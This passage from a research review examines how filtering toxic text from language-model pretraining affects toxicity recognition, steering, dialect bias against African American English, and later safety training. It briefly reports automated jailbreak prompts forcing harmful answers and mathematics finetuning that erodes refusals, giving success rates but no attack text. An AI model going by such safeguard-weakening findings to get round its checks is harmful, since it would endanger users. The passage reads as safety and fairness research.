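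For example, three features in a plane each have an entanglement of 0.5 if their lines are evenly spread, 60 degrees apart. If two of the lines are only 20 degrees apart and the third is as far as possible from both, the features in the close pair each have an entanglement of 0.94 and the third has 0.17. A model that is short of space can therefore keep one feature distinct by crowding the others together.

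Entanglement would make toxicity hard to recognise, because harmless text about a neighbouring concept would also register as partly toxic. It would also make toxicity hard to suppress, because pushing a representation a distance $s$ along $v_i$ also moves it by $s\,(v_i \cdot v_j)$ along $v_j$. With an overlap of 0.8, the other feature changes by 80% as much as the intended one.

Li and colleagues used a toy model with only four dimensions to test whether rare features are more entangled. They generated its training data with three Markov chains, in which the next symbol depends on the current one. The chains shared four symbols but followed different rules, so the model had twelve combinations of chain and symbol to represent. They then varied how much of the data came from one chain and trained ten models on each mixture.

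Features from the chains with plenty of data had an entanglement of about 0.8. Features from the rare chain started out more entangled, but their entanglement fell sharply to near that level as the team added more of the chain's data. (Among twelve directions in four dimensions, at least one pair must overlap by 0.43 or more, so the toy model's features were far more entangled than that minimum.) By analogy, a model that has seen little toxic text should store toxicity in a direction that overlaps heavily with that of another feature.

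### What happened when Li and colleagues added toxic text

They then trained versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of C4 plus a varying amount of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts. The share of 4chan text rose from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, and they trained two models at each step.

The clean text came from C4, which is only relatively clean, given how much of it Perspective flags. The experiment therefore compares training on a little toxic text with training on a lot. The design also reverses the usual confound in filtering experiments. The amount of clean text stayed constant as toxic text was added, so the total grew from 20.1 billion tokens to 25.7 billion, and the models with the most toxic text also trained the longest. The extra training could explain some of their advantage. On ordinary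 web text, however, the model with 10% toxic data had a loss of 2.62, against 2.60 for the clean one, so the additional tokens hadn't made it a better language model in general.

Recognition improved steadily as the share of 4chan text rose. Without finetuning the base model, the team showed it four worked examples and asked it whether a Toxigen statement was toxic. They published the results as a curve without exact figures, so the size of the improvement is unclear. Still, the result suggests that models trained on little toxic text are worse at Toxigen before finetuning, even though Longpre and colleagues found almost no difference after it.

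Li and colleagues used probes, which are simple classifiers that try to detect a concept in a model's internal numbers by drawing one flat boundary between two groups. They trained a probe on each attention head (a component that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones), using 8,960 Toxigen texts. Average accuracy was higher in the model with 25% toxic data than in the clean one, by 0.67 to 1.18 points (95% confidence interval). The gain is small, and the test apparently counts every head as a separate observation, although all the heads in a model share the same training. The toxic model also had more heads on which the probe was especially accurate, which is more relevant to the team's purposes.

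They also listed the 50 tokens closest to each model's toxicity direction, and counted about 6 toxic ones for the clean model and 11 for the other. Both lists are mostly word fragments, but they also include ordinary words for groups of people, such as "Gay" in the clean model's list and "Jews" in the other's. So in both models, the direction still mixes toxicity with mentions of minorities.

General ability barely changed as the share of 4chan text increased. Li and colleagues compared MMLU scores using versions of the models trained on equal numbers of tokens. The scores were 31.2% with no 4chan text, 31.5% at 5%, 32.1% at 10%, 32.4% at 15%, 32.8% at 20% and 31.4% at 25%. The steady rise up to 20% may reflect a real effect, but these models scored only six to eight points above guessing. The average across eight other benchmarks was 51% or 52% for every mixture.

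### Whether the toxicity is easier to suppress

If toxic data gives a model a clearer representation of toxicity, the model's toxicity should also be easier to reduce. Li and colleagues tested this with inference-time intervention, a form of steering. They located the toxicity direction in 30 attention heads and, as the model generated text, pushed the heads' activations away from it at one of three strengths. Perspective scored the output's toxicity from 0 to 100. The team also measured loss on web text to see how much the steering damaged the model.

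| Model | Steering | Toxicity on Toxigen prompts | Toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 |
| Clean | Weak | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 |
| Clean | Medium | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 |
| Clean | Strong | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 |
| 10% toxic data | None | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| 10% toxic data | Weak | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| 10% toxic data | Medium | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
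| 10% toxic data | Strong | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained on toxic data wrote more toxic text than the clean model. With weak steering, it wrote less toxic text on Toxigen prompts than the clean model did with strong steering, and with much less damage (a loss of 2.65 against 2.88). The advantage is smaller on RealToxicityPrompts, where medium steering of the toxic model and strong steering of the clean one had nearly the same effect at nearly the same loss.

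The losses fit the entanglement theory less well than the toxicity scores do. Strong steering raised the toxic model's loss by 0.61 and the clean model's by only 0.28, but if toxicity is less entangled with other features in the toxic model, steering should do less collateral damage there. The same nominal strength may push the toxic model harder, because the usual version of this method scales the push to how much a model's activations vary along the chosen direction. Comparing the models at equal loss avoids this problem, and the toxic model then generally did better.

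The benefit peaked at around 10% toxic data. Beyond that, steered models became more toxic again, but remained less toxic than the steered clean model. The model with 10% toxic data was also less toxic than the clean model after ordinary post-training. After direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts was 13.02 for the model with 10% toxic data and 29.67 for the clean model. The gap was much smaller after supervised finetuning, which trains a model on examples of good answers, with scores of 25.78 and 28.00. Li and colleagues also attacked the models with automatically generated prompts designed to force harmful answers. Without steering, these prompts succeeded at least 80% of the time against either model. With strong steering, they succeeded 46% of the time against the clean model and 38.5% against the model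 with 10% toxic data.

The link between these results and entanglement is still a hypothesis. Li and colleagues measured entanglement in the toy model but not in OLMo-1B. Probe accuracy does not measure entanglement, because a probe can separate toxic from harmless text along a direction that also overlaps heavily with other features. A model trained on 4chan may simply have learned more insults and slang, which would explain the recognition results equally well. The broader idea that a model sometimes has to understand harmful behaviour to resist engaging in it is also speculative, according to O'Brien and colleagues.

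### Does the added text have to be toxic?

4chan differs from C4 in its subjects, conversational style and slang as well as its toxicity, so training on any lively forum might have improved recognition of toxicity. *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (Wang, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) tests this experimentally.

They started with a checkpoint of OLMo-1B from shortly before the end of its pretraining on Dolma, a corpus from which Soldaini and colleagues had filtered hateful and sexual text. They repeated the last 4 billion tokens of training with several changes to the data. In one version, about 5% of the data consisted of Reddit documents that would have failed Dolma's toxicity filter. In another, they added only the sentences from such documents that a classifier scored as not toxic. They trained three models for each version and compared them with the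 original OLMo-1B. To measure how well the models recognised toxicity, they trained probes on 8,000 comments from CivilComments, a dataset of online comments with toxicity labels, and tested them on 2,000 more.

The original model was the worst at recognising toxicity. Adding the toxic Reddit sentences helped, but adding the harmless ones didn't. The harmless version contained less Reddit text overall (97 million tokens against 212 million), but if familiarity with Reddit were the cause, even that amount should have had some effect. All the versions were equally good at predicting unseen Dolma text, with perplexities of 10.82 or 10.83, so a test of general ability would not have shown the difference.

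The team also found that a model can learn to recognise toxic text without learning to write it. They kept the toxic sentences in the training data but excluded their tokens from the loss:

$$L = -\sum_{i\,:\,x_i\ \text{not toxic}} \log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}).$$

This rule never trains the model to predict a toxic token. But toxic tokens still appear among the earlier words $x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}$, and the model has to use their meaning to predict the harmless words that follow, such as another user's objection to an insult. Models trained this way recognised toxicity better than models trained ordinarily on the same documents, and wrote less toxic text.

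This suggests that models learn to recognise abuse by seeing it with the text around it, and don't need practice at producing it. That fits the large effect of removing books from the Pile. It would also explain why a filter that deletes whole documents harms recognition, since it removes the replies along with the insults.

Wang, Finlayson and colleagues also post-trained their models on 150,000 examples of instructions and answers. Every model became better at recognising toxicity, but the models whose pretraining included toxic text but excluded it from the loss still had the best balance between recognising toxicity and not writing it. Longpre and colleagues likewise found that finetuning helped but did not remove the differences from pretraining.

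One limitation of the experiment is that the toxic text came at the very end of pretraining. A model may retain more of what it saw last, so the same documents scattered throughout training might have had less effect. The team argue instead that exposure throughout pretraining would help more, and suggest training a model from scratch as a next step.

### What developers have done about it

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on a family of open models with up to 70 billion parameters, gives this loss as a reason not to filter. Meta excluded some sites that held a lot of personal information, but did not filter the datasets further, so that the models could be used for more tasks, such as classifying hate speech. It also wanted to avoid accidentally removing text about some demographic groups, and expected the models to need fewer examples in safety training.

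Meta cited earlier research for these claims, and its discussion of pretraining safety doesn't compare Llama 2 with a filtered version of the same model. Meta acknowledged that the base models were no better than others on a test of toxic generation, and speculated that the light filtering was responsible. It warned that anyone deploying them should first do significant safety tuning.

Meta's decision to keep toxic text may have mattered less than it appears. Meta estimated that only about 0.2% of the English documents in its corpus were toxic, compared with the 24% of C4 that Perspective scores above 0.5. Much of that gap is probably due to the method. Meta used a different classifier and averaged its scores across each document's lines, so a long discussion with a few abusive lines would count as harmless. Removing every document that this method classed as toxic would therefore have left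 most of the abuse in the corpus.

Meta did filter the pretraining data for Llama 3. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues report that Meta, and Google for its Gemma models, removed toxic or sexually explicit material using criteria that neither company has fully disclosed. *Toxicity of the Commons* mentions that Meta used a list of unwanted websites. Such a list can exclude a pornography site but leave the hateful comments under a newspaper article, so this part of Meta's filtering may do little harm to the model's ability to recognise toxicity.

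It is also unclear how far the experimental results apply to models of this size, since the filtered models that showed a loss had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. The answer largely depends on whether the share of toxic text in the training data matters or the total amount. When Wang, Finlayson and colleagues increased the toxic text from 20 million to 320 million tokens in a training run of a billion, recognition kept improving, but the share and the amount rose together, as they did in the 4chan experiment. A bigger corpus won't help if the share matters, but if the amount does, large models may be fairly safe from this loss. A filter that left just 0.1% toxic text in a corpus of ten trillion tokens would leave 10 billion tokens of it, more than the 5.6 billion tokens of 4chan text used to train Li and colleagues' most toxic model.

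## Why do these models handle minority dialects worse?

Toxicity filters mistakenly remove some harmless text, and do so more often when it is by or about members of a minority. A model trained on the filtered corpus gets less of this text and becomes worse at predicting it. Most of the research concerns African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak. It has its own grammatical rules, such as leaving out "is" ("he at home") and using "be" for habitual actions ("he be driving").

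Most of the studies identify the dialect with the same tool, a statistical model that Blodgett, Green and O'Connor published in 2016. They built it by combining 60 million tweets with known locations and US census data on race and ethnicity. It estimates how likely a text is to belong to each of four categories: African American English, Hispanic-aligned English, white-aligned English (the variety associated with white Americans) and other. Any systematic error in this tool therefore affects most of the evidence below.

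### Why classifiers flag harmless text

The bias begins with the people who label the training examples. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, studied two collections of tweets that researchers often use to train toxicity classifiers. Crowdworkers had labelled about 25,000 tweets in one and 100,000 in the other. The more a tweet resembled African American English, the more likely the crowdworkers were to label it offensive (a correlation of 0.42 in the smaller collection) or abusive (0.35 in the larger). Some words that are insulting from an outsider are harmless between Black speakers, but the crowdworkers often didn't know the dialect and misread it.

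Classifiers trained on these labels reproduced the bias. The one trained on the smaller collection wrongly flagged 46.3% of tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. The one trained on the larger collection wrongly flagged 26.0% and 4.5%, respectively, as abusive. These errors were measured against the crowdworkers' labels. Since the crowdworkers were too quick to call the dialect offensive, the actual error rates for African American English are probably higher.

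The gap was smaller on ordinary tweets. The smaller collection came from a search for terms in a hate-speech database, so it contains unusually many borderline cases. When Sap and colleagues ran the same classifiers on a general sample of Twitter, tweets in African American English were about twice as likely as white-aligned ones to be called offensive or abusive. Among users who had reported their own race, a comparison that doesn't depend on the dialect tool, tweets by African Americans were 1.5 times as likely to be called offensive. Both comparisons assume that the average tweet is equally toxic in either group, which the team acknowledged they had not tested. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found the same kind of bias in classifiers trained on five Twitter datasets.

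Perspective, the tool used in most toxicity filtering experiments, has this problem too. In African American English, "I saw his ass yesterday" means the same as "I saw him yesterday", but Perspective gave the first a toxicity score of 95% and the second a score of 6%. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) scored larger samples of tweets and found that 27.9% of those in African American English exceeded 0.5, compared with 15.4% of those in white-aligned English.

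Classifiers also react to the names of minority groups. People direct a lot of abuse at gay people and Muslims, so the words "gay" and "Muslim" are common in toxic comments, and a classifier learns to treat them as evidence of toxicity. In text from an unfiltered model trained by Welbl and colleagues, "gay" appeared in 0.7% of all samples but in 4.1% of those that Perspective scored above 0.5 for toxicity. As a rough check, one member of the team read 50 flagged samples and judged 32% of them harmless, 34% toxic and 34% unclear.

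### How much minority text the filters remove

If a filter wrongly removes harmless documents in one dialect at a higher rate than in others, that dialect's share of the corpus shrinks. Suppose a corpus has a million harmless documents, 1% in African American English and the rest in white-aligned English, and a filter makes mistakes at the same rates as Sap and colleagues' second classifier.

| Invented corpus | White-aligned English | African American English |
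|---|---|---|
| Harmless documents before filtering | 990,000 | 10,000 |
| False-positive rate | 4.5% | 26.0% |
| Harmless documents removed | 44,550 | 2,600 |
| Harmless documents kept | 945,450 | 7,400 |
| Share of what is kept | 99.22% | 0.78% |

The filter removes only 4.7% of the harmless text overall, so a developer who looked at the total would think it mild. But it removes more than a quarter of the text in African American English, whose share of the corpus falls from 1% to 0.78%. If the dialect's original share is $s$, and the false-positive rates are $f_A$ for African American English and $f_W$ for white-aligned English, the new share is

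$$s' = \frac{s\,(1-f_A)}{s\,(1-f_A) + (1-s)(1-f_W)}.$$

For a rare dialect, the share after filtering is about $s$ times the ratio $(1-f_A)/(1-f_W)$, which is 0.77 here. A second filter with the same bias but independent errors would multiply the share by 0.77 again, reducing it to about 0.6%.

A filter that removes more of a dialect doesn't always reduce the dialect's share of the data by more. Perspective scores 27.9% of tweets in African American English and 15.4% of other tweets above 0.5. If the filter removed text at those rates, slightly more African American English would disappear than in the table, but its share would fall less, to 0.85%, because the filter would also remove much more of everything else.

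In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) compared the C4 corpus with a version made without its blocklist of obscene words. The blocklist removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in white-aligned English and 7.2% of the rest. In the filtered corpus, 97.8% of documents were in white-aligned English, 0.07% in African American English and 0.09% in Hispanic-aligned English.

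These removal rates include pages the blocklist was meant to catch, so they are not false-positive rates. Many of the removed pages were harmless, though. When the team clustered 100,000 of them by topic, only 31% fell into largely sexual clusters. Other clusters covered medicine, science, law and politics. The blocklist removed about 8% of documents but 21% of tokens, because a long page has more chances to contain a listed word.

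Dodge and colleagues also found that, of the identity terms they checked for gender, sexual orientation, race and religion, those for sexual orientation were the most strongly associated with removal. In a sample of 50 removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", most were offensive or sexual, as the blocklist intends. But 22% of those with "lesbian" and 36% of those with "gay" were neither, and several of these were about same-sex marriage or dating.

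The 42% figure is uncertain because the dialect tool was made for tweets and works poorly on web pages. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, asked three native speakers of African American English to read C4 documents that the tool had assigned to the dialect. They found features of the dialect in 45% of the documents to which the tool gave a probability of 0.5 to 0.6, but in only 23% of those above 0.9. Many of the documents without these features were lists of search terms or of artists such as Lil Wayne. Such pages may contain more obscenities than everyday speech, in which case the blocklist removes less than 42% of natural African American English.

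Other evidence from the same study suggests that the blocklist does remove the dialect itself. Deas and colleagues used a separate tool to detect 17 grammatical constructions, and all of them were less frequent in the version of C4 made with the blocklist. Omitting "is" or "are" was the most frequent construction without the blocklist, but was much less prominent with it. The blocklist therefore changes both how much of the dialect is in the training data and which of its features appear there.

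### How well filtered models predict this text

Welbl and colleagues at DeepMind tested whether these removals matter by training models on filtered text. Their standard model had 1.4 billion parameters and trained on C4. They trained three more for the same number of steps after removing documents with Perspective scores above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05. For comparison, they also trained an unfiltered model with 417 million parameters. In the table, the least toxic C4 pages score below 0.1 and the most toxic score at least 0.5.

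| Model | C4 documents kept | Loss on least toxic C4 pages | Loss on most toxic C4 pages | Loss on Wikipedia | LAMBADA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, 1.4 billion parameters | 100% | 2.30 | 2.62 | 2.87 | 50.1% |
| Threshold 0.2 | 85% | 2.33 | 3.16 | 2.93 | 48.5% |
| Threshold 0.1 | 57% | 2.32 | 3.28 | 2.97 | 43.9% |
| Threshold 0.05 | 22% | 2.47 | 3.52 | 3.14 | 34.9% |
| Unfiltered, 417 million parameters | 100% | 2.55 | 2.91 | 3.19 | 41.9% |

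The model trained with the strictest filter predicted general text about as poorly as an unfiltered model less than a third of its size. It scored seven points lower than that smaller model on LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of passages from novels, so the filter may have removed a lot of fiction or similar text. The lenient filter did much less damage, raising loss by 0.03 on the least toxic pages but by 0.54 on the most toxic.

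The amounts removed at these thresholds overlap with those in Longpre and colleagues' experiment, even though the thresholds sound far stricter. A threshold of 0.2 removed 15% of documents here, about the same share as a threshold of 0.7 removed there. Welbl and colleagues found that only 0.6% of C4 scored 0.5 or more, whereas Longpre and colleagues found 24%. Changes to Perspective between the two studies and differences in how each team prepared the documents may explain the discrepancy. The share of text removed is therefore a better basis for comparison than the threshold.

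Welbl and colleagues calculated how much each filtered model's loss rose above the standard model's on the same text. They used tweets in the two dialects and Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors and about Americans of four ethnic backgrounds. Loss rose for every group, but it rose more for African American English than for white-aligned English, more for actresses than for actors, and more for the minority ethnic groups than for European Americans.

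The standard model was already much worse at African American English, with a loss of 5.53 on tweets in that dialect and 4.77 on white-aligned tweets. Its perplexity was therefore more than twice as high on the African American English tweets. C4's blocklist probably contributed to this gap, because it had already removed much of the dialect from the text used to train all four 1.4-billion-parameter models. The experiment therefore measures only the additional damage from the toxicity filter.

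The Wikipedia results are evidence against explaining the dialect's larger increase in loss by difficulty alone. On that explanation, a weaker model declines most on whatever text is hardest for it, regardless of which documents the filter removed. But the standard model predicted sentences about actresses and actors almost equally well (losses of 3.414 and 3.412), and the filtered models did worse on those about actresses. The standard model's loss was lowest on sentences about Hispanic Americans (3.46, compared with 3.68 for European Americans), yet filtering increased the loss most on those sentences.

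The tweets are weaker evidence than the Wikipedia sentences. Perspective scores more of the African American English tweets as toxic, and a model trained without high-scoring text is especially bad at predicting such text. Some of those tweets will really be abusive, so part of the larger increase may be the filter's intended effect, though Perspective's bias makes it hard to say how much.

Filtering reduced toxic output for both dialects. With the standard model, 72% of prompts in African American English led to at least one continuation that Perspective scored as toxic, compared with 59% of white-aligned prompts. With the strictest filter, the figures were 22% and 14%. The remaining gap may come from Perspective. When people rated the continuations, they found similarly little toxicity for the two dialects, both before filtering (0.11 and 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1) and after (0.02 and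 0.04).

Perspective's errors also became more prominent in the filtered model's output. Among samples that Perspective scored above 0.5, 30.2% of those from the most strictly filtered model contained the word "gay", compared with 4.1% of those from the standard model. Filtering further to lower these scores would partly teach the model to avoid mentioning gay people.

### Why average loss can hide the damage

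Loss can also understate bias, as Welbl and colleagues showed with a proof about filters that act on a finished model's output. Suppose that such a filter rejects nearly every text on some topic and accepts it only with probability $\epsilon$. For a document of $n$ tokens, the filter can raise the loss per token by at most

$$\Delta L \le -\frac{\ln \epsilon}{n}.$$

The filter makes one decision for the whole document, so the penalty is spread over all its tokens. Even if $\epsilon$ is one in a hundred million, the loss per token on a 500-token document rises by at most 0.037. A system that almost never wrote about actresses could therefore have nearly the same loss on text about them as an unbiased system.

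The proof doesn't cover filtering before pretraining, but a similar problem could arise there. A model might learn to predict text about a topic well from the few documents left after filtering, yet rarely generate text about it. Welbl and colleagues conclude that a large gap in loss can demonstrate bias, but that a model may still be biased when the gap is small.

### How the models respond to dialect speakers

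The main evidence on how such models treat users is indirect. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) tested four ways of making GPT-2 medium less toxic. OpenAI had already pretrained this small model on unfiltered web text, and none of the four methods changed that original data.

Of the four methods, the closest to pretraining on filtered text was training the model further on comments labelled as non-toxic. The other three acted while the model was generating text. Plug-and-play steering (PPLM) used a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's activations. GeDi combined the model's predictions with those of a second, smaller model trained to distinguish toxic from non-toxic text. Output filtering generated ten continuations and kept the least toxic. All four methods relied on the same labelled comments, so any bias in the labels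 could affect them all.

The team tested the models on non-toxic tweets in African American English and on white-aligned English versions of the same tweets, which controlled for subject matter, unlike the comparison by Welbl and colleagues. Perplexity rose on both versions, but more on the African American English ones. It also rose disproportionately on tweets that mentioned minorities. With plug-and-play steering, for example, it increased 4.3-fold on those tweets and 2.1-fold on white-aligned ones.

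Stronger detoxification widened the gap. The original model's perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on white-aligned English. As the team increased the strength of GeDi, the ratio reached almost 400. That ratio is weak evidence about data filtering, since GeDi at full strength overrides most of what the model has learned. It is more relevant that the gap widened under every method whose perplexity the team measured.

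Xu and colleagues then gave the models the first halves of 50 tweets in each dialect and had crowdworkers compare the continuations with those of the original GPT-2. The detoxified models wrote less toxic text, but their continuations of African American English were worse in fluency, style and especially relevance to the topic. One prompt described confronting a man who was being disrespectful to a woman. GeDi continued the white-aligned version in intelligible English, but continued the African American English version with "Mine uh unlimited number of vistors u".

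Further training on non-toxic comments was the only method that didn't make the text less fluent overall, so pretraining on filtered data may also do less damage than the generation methods. But the further training still made GPT-2 more likely to change the subject when the prompt was in African American English. A model pretrained on filtered text could do better or worse on these prompts, because it would never have learned much of the dialect, whereas GPT-2 had learned some before the further training shifted it away from the dialect.

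Speakers of minority dialects would have to switch to white-aligned English for the system to work properly. Xu and colleagues also give the example of Zo, a Microsoft chatbot that would discuss Christianity but not Islam. Zo's restrictions may not have come from its pretraining data, so the example illustrates the harm but doesn't show that data filtering causes it.

### Do recent corpora and models have the same problem?

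Newer corpora still contain very little African American English. Deas and colleagues examined 12 open pretraining corpora with the same dialect tool. Among the general-purpose ones, the dialect's share of documents ranged from 0.007% in RedPajama to 0.18% in RedPajama-v2, which is relatively lightly filtered. The share was lowest, at 0.0009%, in FineWeb-Edu, which is filtered to keep only educational pages. Deas and colleagues also tested 16 filters for language, toxicity or quality, and most were more likely to keep white-aligned text than African American English, particularly among social media posts and song lyrics.

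*What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026) examines a different kind of representation, mentions of real people. The researchers ran seven filters over samples of Common Crawl from August 2024, each with about 103,000 documents and 128,000 mentions of people whose gender and origin they could look up. They classed people as "post-colonial" if they came from former colonies or belonged to minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. The table gives the percentage of mentions that each filter removed.

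| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's blocklist | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| Hate-speech word list | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Perspective, threshold 0.8 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Dolma's hate-speech classifier | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Profanity classifier used for the Pile | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.52 |
| Quality classifier based on Wikipedia | 15.1 | 17.2 | 12.7 | 11.2 |
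| Quality classifier based on pages linked from Reddit | 44.6 | 42.6 | 33.1 | 33.4 |

Each of the five harm filters removed a larger share of mentions for some group of women than for any group of men. The filters didn't consistently penalize people by origin, and C4's blocklist removed more mentions of Western people than of post-colonial people of the same gender. Part of the gender gap comes from pornography. Among Western women whose mentions were removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, which wasn't among the most common in the unfiltered samples. A developer may want to remove sentences about these actors. The men whose mentions were removed had similar occupations to men in general.

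The quality filters had the opposite effect on gender and removed far more text, so their effect could outweigh that of the harm filters. However, they were poor substitutes for the harm filters. The quality filter based on Reddit links discarded 45% of the sentences but kept 69% of those the harm filters had flagged.

Quality and language filters can also disadvantage groups, even when they don't judge toxicity. Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, used the "about" pages of 10.3 million websites to identify who had created each site, then applied ten such filters to other pages from the same sites. One widely used set of rules removed 47% of pages from sites about women's fashion and 19% from sites about law, apparently because product listings contain little continuous prose. Regions differed less, with 31% of pages removed for Eastern Asia and 26% for Northern Europe.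 Filters that identify English could also remove English pages from countries where English isn't the main language, because they assume that each page is in only one language. Lucy and colleagues did not measure race, gender or dialect, so their results don't show how much African American English these filters remove.

Quality filters are hard to build without preferring some people's language over others'. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) points out that training a filter to favour text like Wikipedia, books and news means judging whose language belongs in the corpus.

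No known published experiment tests whether filtering makes a recent large model worse at minority dialects. The best evidence from models pretrained on filtered text is still Welbl and colleagues' 2021 experiment, which used models with 1.4 billion parameters. Deas and colleagues studied corpora, and Stranisci and Hardmeier leave the effect on trained models to future work. As with toxicity identification, larger models may suffer less if performance depends on the total amount of text in minority dialects rather than its share of the training data. Post-training could also narrow or widen the gap.

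Stranisci and Hardmeier also reviewed 55 technical reports and found that recent ones tend to describe filtering vaguely or not at all. They list ten models or model families, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, whose reports mention no filtering of pretraining data for harm. They found few attempts to keep filters from removing text about minorities. An exception is Dolma, whose developers checked their toxicity classifier on several dialects of English.

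### Possible remedies

Dodge and colleagues recommend against filtering web text with blocklists, because whether a word is offensive depends on who uses it and where. Switching to a classifier helps only if its training labels are less biased than the blocklist. Sap and colleagues tested a way to reduce bias in such labels. They asked crowdworkers to rate 1,351 tweets and told some of them the likely dialect of each tweet or the likely race of its author. Workers without this information said that 42.5% of the tweets in African American English could offend someone. This fell to 33.1% among workers told the likely dialect and 30.1% among those told the likely race.

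That is a substantial change for a few lines of instructions, but the team didn't train a classifier on the new labels or use one to filter a corpus. The method also depends on the dialect tool, which is much less reliable on web pages than on tweets. Recruiting native speakers as labellers would avoid that problem but might not settle which texts to keep. Deas and colleagues' three annotators agreed fairly well on whether a text contained features of the dialect, but hardly at all on whether it was appropriate for a model to write or whether it reinforced a stereotype.

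A higher threshold would spare more harmless text in every dialect but also let through more toxic text. Welbl and colleagues warn that their thresholds, all 0.2 or lower, remove many documents for which Perspective's rating is uncertain, and that Jigsaw's efforts to reduce bias in the tool focus on higher scores. They didn't train a model with a higher threshold, so it is unknown whether this would close the gap between dialects. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's test, Perspective with a threshold of 0.8 removed almost equal shares of the four groups, but it removed so little that the shares could hardly have differed much. At 0.5, Perspective still flags tweets in African American English 1.8 times as often as white-aligned ones.

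Developers could instead reweight the corpus by repeating the surviving minority text more often. In the invented corpus above, showing each remaining document in African American English about 1.3 times as often as the others would restore the dialect's original share. For C4's blocklist, the figure is about 1.6, well within the number of repetitions that seem harmless in general. But none of these studies tested reweighting, and it can't bring back constructions or subjects that the filter has removed almost completely.

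The surviving text may also represent the dialect poorly. Deas and colleagues found rap lyrics and posts from companies imitating the dialect among the C4 documents that the tool had labeled African American English. They estimate that over a quarter of C4's texts in the dialect may be inappropriate for a model to reproduce, although disagreement among their annotators makes that figure very uncertain. Training repeatedly on these documents could make a model better at predicting African American English while also teaching it a caricature of how people speak.

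## Is a model that has seen less harmful text easier to make safe?

Developers usually filter out harmful text to make the finished assistant behave better, but its behaviour also depends on post-training. Filtering could make safety training easier, since the model starts with fewer harmful tendencies. It could also make safety training harder, because a model has to recognise a harmful request to refuse it, and models pretrained without toxic text are worse at recognising toxicity. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* found one sign that filtering can make a model harder to make safe. A small model was easier to steer away from toxic output if its training data had included some 4chan text.

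In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested this more fully with models of 1.7 billion parameters. They compared pretraining on a whole corpus, on only the safe part, and on the safe part plus several kinds of replacement for the rest. The corpus combined educational web pages, programming questions, mathematics and machine-written textbooks.

### Replacing harmful text instead of deleting it

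To find the harmful text, the team had one of OpenAI's GPT-4 models score a sample of web pages from 0 to 5. A page scores 0 only if it suits everyone, including children. Mild swearing gets a 1, medical or financial advice without a disclaimer a 2, stereotypes or non-graphic sexual content a 3, slurs or conspiracy theories a 4, and violent threats a 5.

For the rest of the corpus, the team scored each page with both a small classifier trained on about 10,000 labelled examples and a larger language model that followed the same written scale, then used the higher score. Using the higher score lets few harmful pages through but wrongly flags many harmless ones. One model that the team tried but didn't adopt gave a page of Christmas worksheets for kindergartners a 3, with "illegal activity" as the reason.

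Meta's Llama 3.1 8B then rewrote the pages that scored 1 to 3 in a dozen formats, such as podcasts, textbook chapters and conversations between parent and child. Its instructions were to keep the facts, explain why the subject was sensitive, and make every sentence harmless even out of context. One original is a web page for a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, with a short caption and a lot of website boilerplate. In the rewrite, a parent tells a child what lynching was and how it grew out of racism. Most of that explanation isn't in the original, so Llama must have added it.

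The rewritten text came to more than 100 billion tokens. As a rule of thumb, a model needs about two operations per parameter to write a token and six to train on one. Writing this much with an 8-billion-parameter model therefore takes about a quarter of the computation needed to train a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 600 billion tokens. The fraction would be far smaller if the model being trained were large.

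The team instead turned the pages that scored 4 or 5 into dialogues in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other politely refuses, explains why and, where possible, suggests an alternative. Llama then turned the dialogues into short educational articles about the ethical principle involved, which the team called moral education.

They also tried tagging harmful text by inserting a special marker at random positions in unsafe passages and never in safe ones. The markers made up 5% of an unsafe passage's length, which worked better than 3% or 10%. A model trained this way learns to predict the marker where text is harmful. When generating answers, the team's program keeps several candidate continuations at each step, discards the half for which the model gives the marker the highest probability, and continues with the most probable of the rest.

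### What each change did

Given the beginning of a harmful text, the standard base model continued it harmfully 44% of the time, compared with 11% for the base model with the safety changes. After the team post-trained every version on ordinary conversations and examples of refusals, all of them refused nearly every harmful request. A developer who stopped testing there would have seen almost no difference.

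The differences came back when the team finetuned the models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Such finetuning is common and unrelated to safety, but it can weaken what a model learned in safety training. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests each model complied with afterwards, and its scores on standard benchmarks. Each row from the third onwards adds something to the row above.

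| Pretraining data | Harmful requests answered | Average of nine benchmarks | TriviaQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole corpus | 38.8 | 42.8 | 35.2 | 27.4 |
| Safe text only (score 0) | 43.8 | 42.7 | 34.6 | 27.1 |
| + rewritten text | 33.6 | 43.5 | 33.0 | 28.7 |
| + refusal dialogues | 25.1 | not reported | not reported | not reported |
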